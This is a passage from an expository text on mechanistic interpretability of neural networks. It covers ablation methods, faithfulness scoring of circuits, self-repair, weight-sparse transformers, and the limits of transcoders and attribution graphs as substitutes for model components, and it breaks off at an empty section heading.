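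*Resample ablation*, often called activation patching, replaces an activation outside the circuit with the one from a run on another prompt, usually a *counterfactual* prompt such as the same sentence with different names. If all the replacement activations come from one counterfactual prompt, they are consistent with one another. But the circuit still runs on the original prompt, so it and its surround are processing different sentences.

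*Optimal ablation*, which Li and Janson (2024) present in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, uses the constant c that gives the ablated model the lowest expected loss L:

c* = the c that minimises E[L(M(x | do(a = c)))]

Any constant removes all information about the current prompt, but one tuned for low loss does the least additional damage. Li and Janson report that using it leads to smaller circuits with lower loss than earlier ablation methods. Like the calibrated noise in the large cortex model, the tuned constant is open to the objection that it can make up for something the circuit lacks.

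### An example with two activations

Suppose two activations, a and b, are both 0 on half of all prompts and both 1 on the other half. A later unit computes their absolute difference, d = |a − b|. In the intact network d is always 0, so the unit never fires. A researcher ablates b but keeps a and the unit.

| Replacement for b | Does b ever have this value? | Output of the unit |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Yes | 1 on half of the prompts |
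| Mean (0.5) | No | 0.5 on every prompt |
| Value from a random other prompt | Yes | 1 on half of the prompts |

Mean ablation gives b a value it never otherwise takes. Whether this matters depends on the parts that read the unit. If they respond only to outputs above 0.75, they do not respond to the mean, but if they respond to anything above 0.25, they respond every time.

Resampling preserves how often b takes each value, but it destroys the relation between a and b, so a unit that never fires in the intact network now fires half the time. Independent spike trains likewise destroyed the correlations in simulated networks.

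Optimal ablation does not solve the problem. If the loss is the average of d², it is 0.5 for zero and for resampling, and 0.25 for the mean. No other constant gives a loss below 0.5, so optimal ablation would choose the mean, which is the impossible value.

### Causal scrubbing

In *causal scrubbing*, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, the replacement values depend on the researcher's explanation of the circuit. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes two conditions. If two values of an activation have the same meaning under the explanation, swapping them must not affect performance. If an activation is irrelevant under the explanation, replacing it with any value it takes on ordinary text must not affect performance either.

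In the example, a researcher might claim that b is irrelevant. The test then replaces b with its value on a random prompt, the unit fires half the time, and the claim fails. If the researcher instead claims that a and b both record whether a quotation mark is still open, the test can replace b only with its value on a prompt where the quotation mark is in the same state. b then still equals a, and the unit doesn't fire. A correct explanation therefore produces a realistic surround, while a wrong one tends to produce combinations of values that disrupt the model.

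The full method also separates every path from the input to the output, so that two later parts can receive different versions of the same activation. In each layer of GPT-2 small, a path can go through one of twelve heads or skip them, and then go through the MLP or skip it. This gives 26 options per layer and almost 10¹⁷ paths over twelve layers, even without counting token positions. Miller and colleagues point out that the number of paths often makes the method impractical.

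### How the method changes the score

The circuit that Wang and colleagues published in 2022 for the Mary-and-John task is the most studied circuit in a language model. Its score of 87% came from one particular procedure. Miller and colleagues varied the details:

| Change to the procedure | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections between parts instead of whole heads | Substantially higher |
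| Resample instead of using the mean | Lower, though clearly so only for whole heads |
| Ablate at every token position instead of specific ones | Lower |
| Calculate the mean from more prompts | Higher |
| Use only sentences that begin with the repeated name | Higher |
| Average the percentages for single prompts | Substantially higher |

Ablating heads differs from ablating connections because removing a head changes what every later part receives from it, whereas removing a connection directly affects only one recipient. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections at specific positions. In the version of the test closest to that description, the median score was well over 100%, meaning that the isolated circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did.

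The last row of the table concerns only how the score is calculated. Suppose that the full model's lead for the right name is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and that the circuit's leads are 3.5 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average lead by the full model's average lead gives 98%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 88% and 500%, which average 294%. On real prompts, the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. An average near 100% can therefore hide large errors in both directions.

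Miller and colleagues argue that we can't say which procedure gives the correct score until we specify the task more exactly. They demonstrate this with a tiny transformer whose algorithm is known because a program called Tracr compiled its weights from code instead of training them. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One connection carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Resampling leaves this information intact, so the circuit doesn't need to include the connection, but zero ablation destroys the information, which makes the connection essential.

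Conmy and colleagues had tested three automatic circuit-finding methods on this model. The methods used resampling or approximations of it, but the team compared their results with the circuit that zero ablation requires, and all three appeared to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on connections, then compared the results of all three with the circuit that resampling requires. All three methods recovered that circuit perfectly.

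Some ablations suit a research question better than others. A researcher who wants to know how GPT-2 chooses between two names should keep the information that a name comes next, and mean ablation over similar sentences does this. Someone who also wants to know how the model recognises that a name comes next should use zero ablation. But the result about GPT-2 is still incomplete unless it specifies the ablation, and some choices, such as the number of prompts in an average, have no connection to the research question.

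The original test left the MLPs running, so it could not show how much the 26 heads depend on them. In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi (2026) permanently removed 30% of the neurons in GPT-2's MLPs, choosing them by the size of their weights. All 26 heads remained, but the Name Movers now worked against the right name, and the model preferred it in only 17.7% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A list of the circuit's heads therefore does not describe a mechanism that works in every surround.

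### Recent tests of circuits

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced a benchmark that fixes many of these choices. It covers four tasks and language models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B, and it pairs each prompt with a fixed counterfactual. It scores methods for finding circuits rather than single circuits. A method proposes circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. The main measure of how closely they match the model is

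CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk, from k = 0 to k = 1

where f is the faithfulness of the circuit C_k that contains a share k of the connections. The best value is 0. Because the formula uses the absolute difference, a circuit that outperforms the model loses points just as one that underperforms does. A second measure, the area under f, rewards high performance instead.

Mueller and colleagues also compared types of ablation. Edge attribution patching uses the model's gradients to estimate the effect of ablating each connection. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2, it produced circuits with a CMD of 0.03 when it used counterfactual values, 0.29 with means and 0.30 with optimal constants. In Qwen-2.5, the three CMDs were much closer together, at 0.15, 0.18 and 0.16.

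The benchmark also uses counterfactual values for scoring, and Mueller and colleagues expected this match to help, so these results do not prove that counterfactual values find better circuits. Their results on a model trained to contain a known circuit support this explanation. In that model, they could measure how well each method ranks the true connections above the others, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Edge attribution patching scored 0.73 with counterfactual values, 0.78 with means and 0.77 with optimal constants, so the large advantage that counterfactual values had in GPT-2 did not appear. However, this is only one small model, and a more elaborate method with counterfactual values did best at 0.81.

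Counterfactual values are also in use on larger models. *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a search for circuits in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B in which every head or MLP outside the circuit takes its activation from another example of the same task. Instead of the lead of one word over another, the score compares all the probabilities for the next token, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ:

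faithfulness = 1 − KL(circuit) / KL(everything replaced)

The search accepts a circuit that scores at least 0.8. This measure is stricter because a circuit cannot pass by getting one comparison right and everything else wrong. But it still allows up to a fifth of the divergence to remain and depends on how the researchers pair the prompts.

*CircuitKIT* (2026) reports a more serious conflict between surrogate surrounds, in a circuit for refusing requests. With a mild counterfactual replacement, the circuit recovered 85% of the measured difference between refusing and complying. With a harder ablation, the circuit pushed the model towards compliance. A score that cannot fall below zero would have hidden this reversal. *CircuitKIT* also tests whether faithfulness indicates which parts of a model can be permanently removed. Across ten ways of ranking the parts, higher faithfulness went with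 lower accuracy after removal (a rank correlation of −0.78). A good score with patched activations is therefore a poor guide to how the circuit will perform when the rest of the model is removed.

### Activations that the network never produces

The example with a and b shows that a combination of values can be unrealistic even when each part takes only values it would really take. The common argument for counterfactual values, which Mueller and colleagues repeat, covers only the individual values. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove a more general result in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose that the real combinations of two activations fill a circle of radius r around the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on its edge. Taking the first value from one and the second from the other gives (r, r), which is outside the circle,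 about 1.41r from the centre. The only shape without such pairs is a box with sides parallel to the axes, which means that the activations can vary independently. The researchers also found that three commonly used methods shift activations away from natural ones.

Not every shift matters. If the next layer's weights cancel a change completely, that layer's output stays the same. Grant and colleagues consider such changes harmless for most claims about the later computation. Other changes activate what they call *hidden pathways*, units that never fire on real input but affect the output after an intervention. They give an example with four activations, h₁ to h₄, and three units:

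u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network answers A if the sum of the units is positive, and B otherwise. Inputs of type A produce the activations (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), and inputs of type B produce (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1). Unit u₃ is 0 in all four cases.

A researcher who wants to find out how the network distinguishes the types might add the difference between their averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to an input of type B. The first type B input becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the answer changes to A, but only because u₃ is now 0.5, since u₁ and u₂ are both 0. The experiment therefore seems to confirm the researcher's hypothesis because of a unit that plays no part in recognising real inputs of type A.

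Some effects of an intervention don't appear in the prompts that a researcher tests. In an extended version of the network, a signal from the context must exceed 1 before the network answers C, but after the intervention, 0.75 is enough. If the signal stays below 0.75 in the test prompts, the intervention looks safe. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how far an intervention moves the activations and testing it in different contexts.

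Grant and colleagues also tried to reduce the problem by adding a training term to methods that learn which directions in the activations carry a concept. The term pulls altered activations towards the average of real ones that have the intended meaning. On artificial data, it reduced the distance between altered and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007 without reducing accuracy, and it helped the learned directions work on new classes. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small weight on the term brought the altered activations closer to natural ones with no loss of accuracy. Smaller shifts make hidden pathways less likely, but Grant and colleagues stress that such pathways are still possible.

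### Training networks that are easier to divide

Researchers can also train a network whose parts depend less on one another, instead of improving the surrogate surround. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, from OpenAI, takes this approach. In the sparsest of its models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron connects to few others. The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right type of quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest circuit that reached a chosen loss with every other node fixed at its average activation over the training text. At the same loss, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models.

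The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark and another records its type. An attention head then copies the type to the end of the string. The reverse test also supports such circuits, because performance collapsed when the researchers ablated only the circuit and left the rest of the network running.

A circuit for counting nested brackets provided stronger evidence. The circuit averages a bracket signal over all the preceding text, so the researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The complete model did fail on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. These failures occurred in intact networks on new inputs, so they cannot be a product of the ablation.

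The researchers acknowledge that their circuits do not fully meet the standard of causal scrubbing. To test whether the exact strength of an activation matters, they restricted each node to two values, which worked for some tasks but not others. They also adjusted the scale and offset of each pruned model's output, and say it is unclear whether this is justified in general.

But they give a good reason to prefer averages to counterfactual prompts. In one task, a model has to track whether a variable is a set or a string. The two prompts in each pair give the variable the same name but different types. Patching from one to the other leaves the name unchanged, so a circuit can pass the test without the parts that copy the name. Averaging over ordinary text removes the name, so the circuit needs those parts to pass.

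*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a blog post about a replication, confirms the main results but argues that the circuits do not match the model's true computations. In the replication, zero ablation usually gave much smaller circuits than mean ablation at the same loss. This is surprising if zero is an arbitrary value. One possible explanation is that the original models also set three quarters of their activations to zero at many points. Zero would then be a node's most common value, while its mean might never occur. Whatever the explanation, both the size and the faithfulness of a circuit depend on the surrogate surround.

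Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than dense models of similar ability, so they are unlikely to replace dense models. To study an existing dense model, the OpenAI researchers trained a sparse model alongside it and connected the two with *bridges*, which translate activations between them at each layer. Training included hybrid passes that started in one model and finished in the other, so each model had to work as part of the other's surround. In one test, the researchers changed the sparse model's record of a quotation mark from double to single and translated this change into the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A second test, about ending a line of code with a colon, worked less well.

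Each hybrid pass in training switches between the models only once, so the two could still disagree when a pass switches several times. Two successful examples are not enough to show that the models compute in the same way. Bridges are an early form of trained substitute, which researchers have developed much further for dense models.

All these tests concern narrow tasks. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* instead examines whether people can understand individual weights over the full range of training text. If they can, explanations would depend less on a researcher's choice of prompts.

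### When later layers compensate

The backup heads that took over from the Name Movers in GPT-2 are an example of *self-repair*, which cannot happen in a surround with fixed values. Self-repair can happen because later parts of the network take the residual stream as input and change their output when a contribution is missing. Transformers also rescale the residual stream before each layer uses it, so removing one contribution makes the others relatively larger.

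Self-repair distorts measurements of a head's importance. Suppose a head adds 3 to the lead for the right answer, and later heads make up 80% of any loss. Removing the head lowers the lead by only 0.6, a fifth of its direct contribution. If the researcher fixes the later heads' activations so that they can't respond, the lead falls by the full 3. Both results are correct, but 3 is the head's direct contribution and 0.6 is what the model loses without it.

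Complete backups are even harder to detect. If either of two heads can do a job alone, removing one has no effect, so testing parts one at a time will make both seem irrelevant. Mueller and colleagues mention a related weakness of ablating each connection separately. Even exact measurements of the individual effects may not predict the effect of removing several connections together.

Researchers can look for such redundancy by testing a circuit with the rest of the model ablated, then removing only the circuit from the full model. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports both tests for 16 prompts in the style of children's stories. On average, circuits of 20 neurons reproduced the target word's original probability almost exactly. Removing such a circuit from the full model typically left 12% of that probability, whereas removing 11 random neurons in one example left 99.8%. For some prompts,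 however, a small circuit was enough to produce the word, and the model could also produce it without that circuit. This indicates parallel pathways but does not prove self-repair, because the other pathways may have been active all along instead of responding to the loss.

### Feedback through generated text

Within one pass, a single head's output cannot affect its own input, so an open-loop test of the head is exact as long as the text does not change. In a circuit that spans several layers, earlier components can affect later ones through heads and MLPs outside the circuit. Replacing the outputs of those outside components with fixed values cuts this feedback loop.

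The circuit tests above also leave out the longer loop through generated text, because they measure only the next token after a prompt the researchers supply. In this way they resemble a brain simulation with replayed feedback.

Small differences can accumulate in generated text. If an isolated circuit chooses the same token as the full model 98% of the time, independently at each step, the probability that their first 100 tokens all match is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. After the first mismatch they have different inputs, and a single word can change everything that follows, for example if it begins a refusal.

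A researcher could let the isolated circuit generate its own text and compare many complete answers with those of the full model. This would include the feedback, but the cause of a difference would be harder to find, since one early token could be responsible. Resampling also becomes harder, because it needs activations from a counterfactual text that matches the original position by position. That text has no counterpart to the tokens the circuit generates, so the researcher has to decide how it should continue.

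### Different circuits with the same score

Another problem is that several different circuits may achieve a perfect score on the same fixed text. Experiments in 2026 demonstrated this in a network small enough to check every possible circuit. The network had two inputs and two hidden layers of two neurons each, and it computed exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one input is 1. It had only ten connections, so there were 1,024 ways to keep some and delete the rest.

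Several circuits gave the right answer for all four possible inputs. Many of them used different neurons, rather than being smaller versions of one another. Choosing the simplest did not narrow them to one, because some had equally few connections in different arrangements. The two leading circuits still performed about equally well when the researchers added noise to the inputs and tried values far outside the original range, such as 10 instead of 1.

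In a second network, trained almost without noise, one circuit performed better under noise and another on larger inputs, so the ranking depended on the test. Some circuits outperformed the full network under noise, which is a flaw in an explanation because an accurate one should also reproduce the network's mistakes.

This is a strong objection to treating a high faithfulness score as proof of having found *the* circuit. If four inputs cannot single out one circuit among 1,024 candidates, even thousands of prompts may not do so in GPT-2 small, whose 144 heads have about 2 × 10⁴³ possible subsets. The comparison has limits, since real prompts test many more situations than the four inputs of XOR, and most subsets of heads would fail badly. Two successful circuits can also be compatible. If a network contains parallel pathways, each circuit may describe a real one, and the mistake would be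 to claim that either is the whole mechanism.

Interventions provide information that inputs and outputs alone do not. The researchers changed a neuron's value in both the full network and a circuit, and checked whether the two outputs changed in the same way. With values in the normal range, one of the two leading circuits matched the full network's changes slightly more closely than the other. Extreme values were uninformative because the neurons' response levels off and most circuits passed the test.

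They then changed neurons that belonged to the full network but not to the circuit, which should have no effect if the circuit is a complete explanation. Values within the normal range changed the output little, but extreme values altered it for both circuits. The researchers concluded that the circuit is not fully isolated from its surround. The work of Grant and colleagues suggests a more cautious reading, since extreme values can activate pathways that the network never uses and are therefore weak evidence about its ordinary operation. The best evidence comes from realistic changes inside the circuit, where the difference was small. The researchers were not convinced that the better circuit was the right one.

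In a normal test, the researcher ablates everything outside the circuit at once, and two errors may cancel each other. Some researchers use a stricter test, in which an optimiser chooses the outside parts whose ablation maximises the loss. A circuit can pass only if it works in many mixtures of real and ablated surround. The researchers make the optimiser use the same choice for a whole batch of prompts, because it could otherwise exploit random noise on single prompts and break even a correct circuit.

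## Running interpretable substitutes inside a language model

Circuit tests keep part of a real network and replace what surrounds it. Researchers can also do the reverse, replacing a part that is hard to understand with a more interpretable substitute and leaving the rest of the network unchanged. If the network still works, the substitute may have captured what the original part does.

Researchers used this arrangement in image classifiers before they used it in language models. In 2021, Cammarata and colleagues studied neurons in an image classifier that respond to curved lines. They worked out how earlier layers build these curve detectors, then wrote the weights of an artificial version by hand. When they replaced the real detectors with the artificial ones, the network recovered much of the accuracy it loses without curve detectors. A hand-written substitute contains only what its makers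 have understood, so this result is good evidence that they found the main mechanism. But the work took a great deal of effort for one small family of neurons, and researchers who study language models train their substitutes instead.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. One proposed explanation is *superposition*, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept over many of them. Trained substitutes are meant to undo this by using many more units, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers call these units *features*.

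A *sparse autoencoder* learns to reproduce an activation. Its encoder converts the activation into feature values, most of which are zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up one fixed vector for each active feature. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that training rewards only accurate reconstruction from a few features. Researchers must check afterwards whether a person can understand the features.

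A sparse autoencoder describes an activation but not how the network computed it. A *transcoder* replaces an MLP's computation, predicting the MLP's output from its input, again through a few active features. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) used transcoders to trace circuits through MLPs. This is difficult with sparse autoencoders because the MLP's non-linear computation lies between one set of features and the next.

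Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, from Anthropic, use a *cross-layer transcoder*. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one:

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) · x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ D(k→ℓ) · a(k), over all layers k up to ℓ

Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, E(ℓ) is the encoder and a(ℓ) holds the feature values. JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. D(k→ℓ) is the decoder from layer k to layer ℓ, and ŷ(ℓ) is the predicted MLP output. Training minimises the squared difference between ŷ and the real output y, plus a penalty for active features. With the extra decoders, a concept that several layers reinforce needs only one feature.

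### Scoring a substitute in the running model

To test a substitute, researchers run the network on ordinary text, replace the real activation with the substitute's output, and let the later layers continue from there. They often score the substitute by how much it raises the model's prediction error, or cross-entropy loss. For one token this loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the original model gave that token 50% and the model with the substitute gives it 40%, the loss rises from 0.69 to 0.92.

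*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) compares substitutes on both this rise and how easily their features can be interpreted. Skip transcoders, which add a direct linear path from the MLP's input to its output, gave the best trade-off.

A low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee a small rise in loss. Suppose an activation is (10, 1) and the later layers use only the second number. A reconstruction of (10, 0) has a squared error of 1, about 1% of the activation's squared length, but it loses the only number the later layers use. A reconstruction of (5, 1) has a squared error of 25, or about 25%, but doesn't change the model's output.

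In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found such a disagreement in Google's Gemma 3 4B. They kept only the most active neurons in each MLP and corrected their combined output with one trained linear map, rather than training new features. The remaining neurons reconstructed the MLP's output much less accurately than transcoders did, but kept the model's predictions closer to the originals, as measured by KL divergence. Adding terms to the correction improved the reconstruction but not the predictions. Some of what transcoders reproduce therefore seems not to affect the model's behaviour.

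The comparison is slightly uneven because Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the linear map partly to reduce the KL divergence, while transcoders usually learn only to reconstruct activations sparsely. Without the map, the pruned neurons did worse than transcoders on both measures, as Ameisen and colleagues also reported.

### Replacing every MLP at once

Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer research model. The largest had 10 million features, with about 88 active per token, and its average reconstruction error was about 11.5%. When it replaced all the MLPs while attention ran normally, the most probable next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. The researchers tested only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement would probably be higher on ordinary text, which includes many easy tokens.

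Errors accumulate in such a replacement model. If each of 30 substituted layers independently keeps 98% of a signal, only 0.98³⁰, or about 55%, remains at the end. Real errors need not be independent, and the total loss can be smaller if several layers lose the same part of the signal or a later layer corrects an earlier error. Errors can also grow faster than in this example, because each transcoder was trained on the original model's activations but receives inputs that earlier substitutes have altered, and it may handle these off-distribution inputs less well.

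Experiments on image models are consistent with accumulating error. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026), an image classifier performed close to its original level when transcoders replaced only late layers, but worse when they replaced all layers for every part of the image. *DifFRACT* (2026) describes replacing 32 MLPs in the image generator FLUX.1[schnell]. The resulting images kept the original composition, object positions and style, but textures, small objects and sharp edges changed.

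How often a substitute agrees with the original model also depends on the test conditions. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a substitute for a 0.6-billion-parameter language model chose the same token as the original 98.7% of the time on the study's own task prompts. Ameisen and colleagues' 50% comes from a different model, transcoders and prompts, so we can't tell from these two figures which substitute is better.

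### A replacement model for a single prompt

A model that agrees with the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a *local replacement model*, which applies to one prompt only:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record every MLP output, attention pattern and normalisation factor.
2. Replace the MLPs with the cross-layer transcoder.
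3. Freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their recorded values.
4. At each layer and token position, add the error ε = y − ŷ as a constant.

An attention pattern is the set of weights a head uses to read from different token positions. A normalisation factor is the number the model divides the residual stream by before a layer uses it. Both normally change with the activations. Once they are fixed, an active feature adds its activation times a constant weight to a later feature's input.

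Researchers can draw these contributions as an *attribution graph*. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible next tokens, and its edges show how much each node contributes directly to another. The full graph can have millions of edges, so researchers remove the least influential parts. Their default settings cut the number of nodes to about a tenth and reduce the share of behaviour explained by about 20%.

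The local replacement model reproduces every activation and output of the original exactly, but only because step 4 forces it to. Each layer's MLP output is now

ŷ + (y − ŷ) = y

whatever ŷ is. The first layer passes on the right values, so the next layer receives the right input, and so on to the end. A transcoder with random weights would match the original just as exactly, and so would one that always returned zero. The match is therefore no evidence that the transcoder works like the MLPs it replaces.

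The difference between the real part and a substitute appears only when the input changes. Suppose the real part doubles its input, so an input of 3 gives 6. To match it, a substitute that returns its input unchanged needs an error term of 3, and one that always returns 0 needs an error term of 6. If an intervention raises the input to 4 and the error terms stay fixed, the real part gives 8, but the substitutes give 7 and 6. Ameisen and colleagues compare their model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and becomes less accurate farther away.

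Like the calibrated noise in the large cortex model, the error terms can make up for any mistake, but researchers can measure how much they contribute. The *replacement score* is the share of influence on the output that an attribution graph traces back to the prompt's tokens instead of to error terms. In one example, it was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with a separate transcoder for each layer. In another case, a model refused a malware request written in scrambled letters. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal.

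### What frozen attention hides

The frozen attention patterns are a recorded surround inside an otherwise working model. They are correct for the original prompt but do not change under an intervention. Suppose a head takes 90% of its information from one name and 10% from another, and changing an earlier feature would reverse these shares in the original model. In the local replacement model, the head would still take 90% from the first name and pass on the wrong information.

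Freezing also leaves unexplained why a head reads from a particular place. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". Language models can complete this by finding the earlier "Aunt" and copying the word after it. For Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, the graph showed a path from the earlier "Sally" to the answer "Sally", but not the search for "Aunt" that led the model there.

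The same problem arose with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the question but didn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. A separate investigation found three features that apparently fire on correct answers, though the researchers still had to guess at much of the mechanism. They describe their graphs as essentially useless in many cases where attention performs the important computation.

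Freezing the normalisation factors prevents the part of self-repair that comes from rescaling, because when a researcher removes one contribution to the residual stream, the others keep their size.

### Comparing predicted and actual effects

Because the match in outputs is guaranteed, Ameisen and colleagues test the mechanism by changing features in the original model and checking whether the effects agree with the graph. When Claude 3.5 Haiku calculates 36 + 59, for example, the graph shows separate paths for the last digit and for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the feature for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98. The tens digit stayed the same, as the separate paths would suggest, and the last digit became 8, as in 9 + 9. But suppressing the feature for the 9 gave 91, not the 92 that the same reasoning would predict.

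Šekrst and Geld discuss another experiment from Anthropic, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When researchers replaced a feature for Texas with one for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. Šekrst and Geld value such tests because the original model produces the result. A misleading substitute would tend to predict effects that do not appear. The test is still not fully independent, since the features that researchers change come from the transcoder.

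However, some predictions are almost bound to succeed. If the graph shows that feature A directly excites feature B, then with frozen attention, changing A's output changes B's input by a nearly fixed amount. Ameisen and colleagues therefore consider the real test to be whether the change in B goes on to affect feature C and the answer as predicted.

They also ran broader comparisons on the 18-layer model:

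| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| A feature's influence on later features according to the graph, against the effect of ablating it, on 20 prompts | Rank correlation of 0.72 |
| The effect of the same change in the local replacement model and the original, one layer later | Cosine similarity of about 0.8 and normalised squared error of about 0.4 |
| The same comparison over many layers | Errors compound, particularly in the size of the effect |

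The rank correlation of 0.72 shows that the graph orders the effects fairly well, so it is a reasonable guide to which features to investigate, but it does not show that the graph predicts the size of the effects. A cosine similarity of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees between the predicted and actual changes, which is already a considerable error after one layer. The researchers suspect that the frozen normalisation factors are partly responsible for the much larger errors in size in later layers.

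Larger transcoders matched the original model's next token more often, but their responses to perturbations were slightly less accurate in direction and, after several layers, much less accurate in size. A researcher who chose a transcoder only by next-token agreement could therefore end up with one that predicts the effects of interventions less well.

These tests do not capture errors that frozen attention would cause, because the researchers froze attention in the original model too. In the case studies, they tended to set features to the negative of their usual value because setting them to zero often had too little effect. They also chose the range of layers that gave the strongest result. Such tests can confirm that a feature matters but are less informative about how much it matters. Extreme values may also activate the hidden pathways that Grant and colleagues described.

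### The right output by a different route

A substitute can be accurate on every activation in its training data and still use a mechanism the model does not have. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives a small example. The model receives a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each, treating every number separately. A transcoder trained on varied lists learns to do the same.

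Olah then made 5% of the training examples the same list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder developed a feature that responded to the whole list and produced all three outputs together. Using one active feature instead of three lowers the sparsity penalty, so training favours this memorisation even though the model processes the list like any other input. Slightly lowering the first number in the list changes only the model's first output, but it weakens the memorised feature and so changes all three of the transcoder's outputs.

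The difference shows up in the *Jacobian*, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Olah added a training term that penalised differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the model's. The memorised feature disappeared, although some of the other features remained slightly distorted. Olah calls these results very preliminary. A perfect match may not be desirable in a real network, because part of the Jacobian may only reflect unrelated concepts that share the same neurons.

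Shabalin and Piotrowski made this comparison in Gemma 3 4B. The similarity between a transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was only about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. Almost all of it came from features that closely copied one of the MLP's neurons. The remaining features alone reached about 0.05.

They also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values. Even with a million features, only about 22,000 had a close counterpart in the other run, and almost half of these were copies of neurons. If a feature appears in one run but not in the other, it is hard to argue that it is a basic part of the model's mechanism.

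Features that do not copy a neuron can still help find concepts. In a test with 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature fired on its phrase in 75.6% of cases, while single neurons did so in almost none. The Jacobian also describes only very small changes, so low Jacobian similarity does not show how a transcoder would respond to a larger intervention.

Cross-layer transcoders can go wrong in another way, by skipping a step. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, built a network that computes

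(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

The network's first layer computes whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d. A single neuron in the second layer combines the results, and the network cannot produce the answer without it. A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers perfectly but never activated a feature in the second layer. Its first-layer features acted as a lookup table: they responded to particular combinations of inputs and wrote the final answer straight into the second layer's output. When the researchers gave each layer its own transcoder, the second one learned to combine the intermediate results.

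The sparsity penalty favors the shortcut. A new feature in a later layer adds its own penalty, but when a feature that is already active writes to one more layer, its penalty rises only a little, because the penalty depends on the combined length of all the feature's output vectors. For example, four output vectors of length 1 have a combined length of √4 = 2 if they belong to one feature, but their lengths add up to 4 if they belong to four separate features.

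Language models show signs of the same tendency. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while separate transcoders had similar numbers across layers. In the cross-layer graphs for Gemma 2 2B, almost all the influence on the answer came from features in the first two layers.

The choice of transcoder can change the explanation of a behaviour. Gemma 2 2B has memorised the MIT licence, a standard software licence in which the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" are followed by "sell". Using separate transcoders for each layer, Lange and colleagues found features for words about selling and features for lists of present-tense verbs. The verb features also fired in a licence the researchers invented. When they reversed these features in the MIT licence, the model wrote "selling" instead. The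 model therefore seemed to combine general grammar with a small amount of memorisation. The cross-layer graph had no counterpart to the verb features and suggested memorisation alone.

Nobody knows the true mechanism in this case, and Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the separate transcoders could be the misleading ones. The experiment with "selling" supports the verb features, because the original model produced the new word. But reversing a feature can change an answer even if that feature didn't produce the original answer.

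Lange and colleagues suggest penalising the output vector for each layer separately, which would increase the penalty for using the shortcut. A reader who had tried this on a Qwen 3 model reported little change in how active features were spread across the layers. Ameisen and colleagues had also recognised the risk. For a prompt about capitals, their cross-layer graph did not show a chain in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced one another. This made the graph easier to read, but the graph would be unfaithful if the original model uses the chain.

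### Trained adapters between networks

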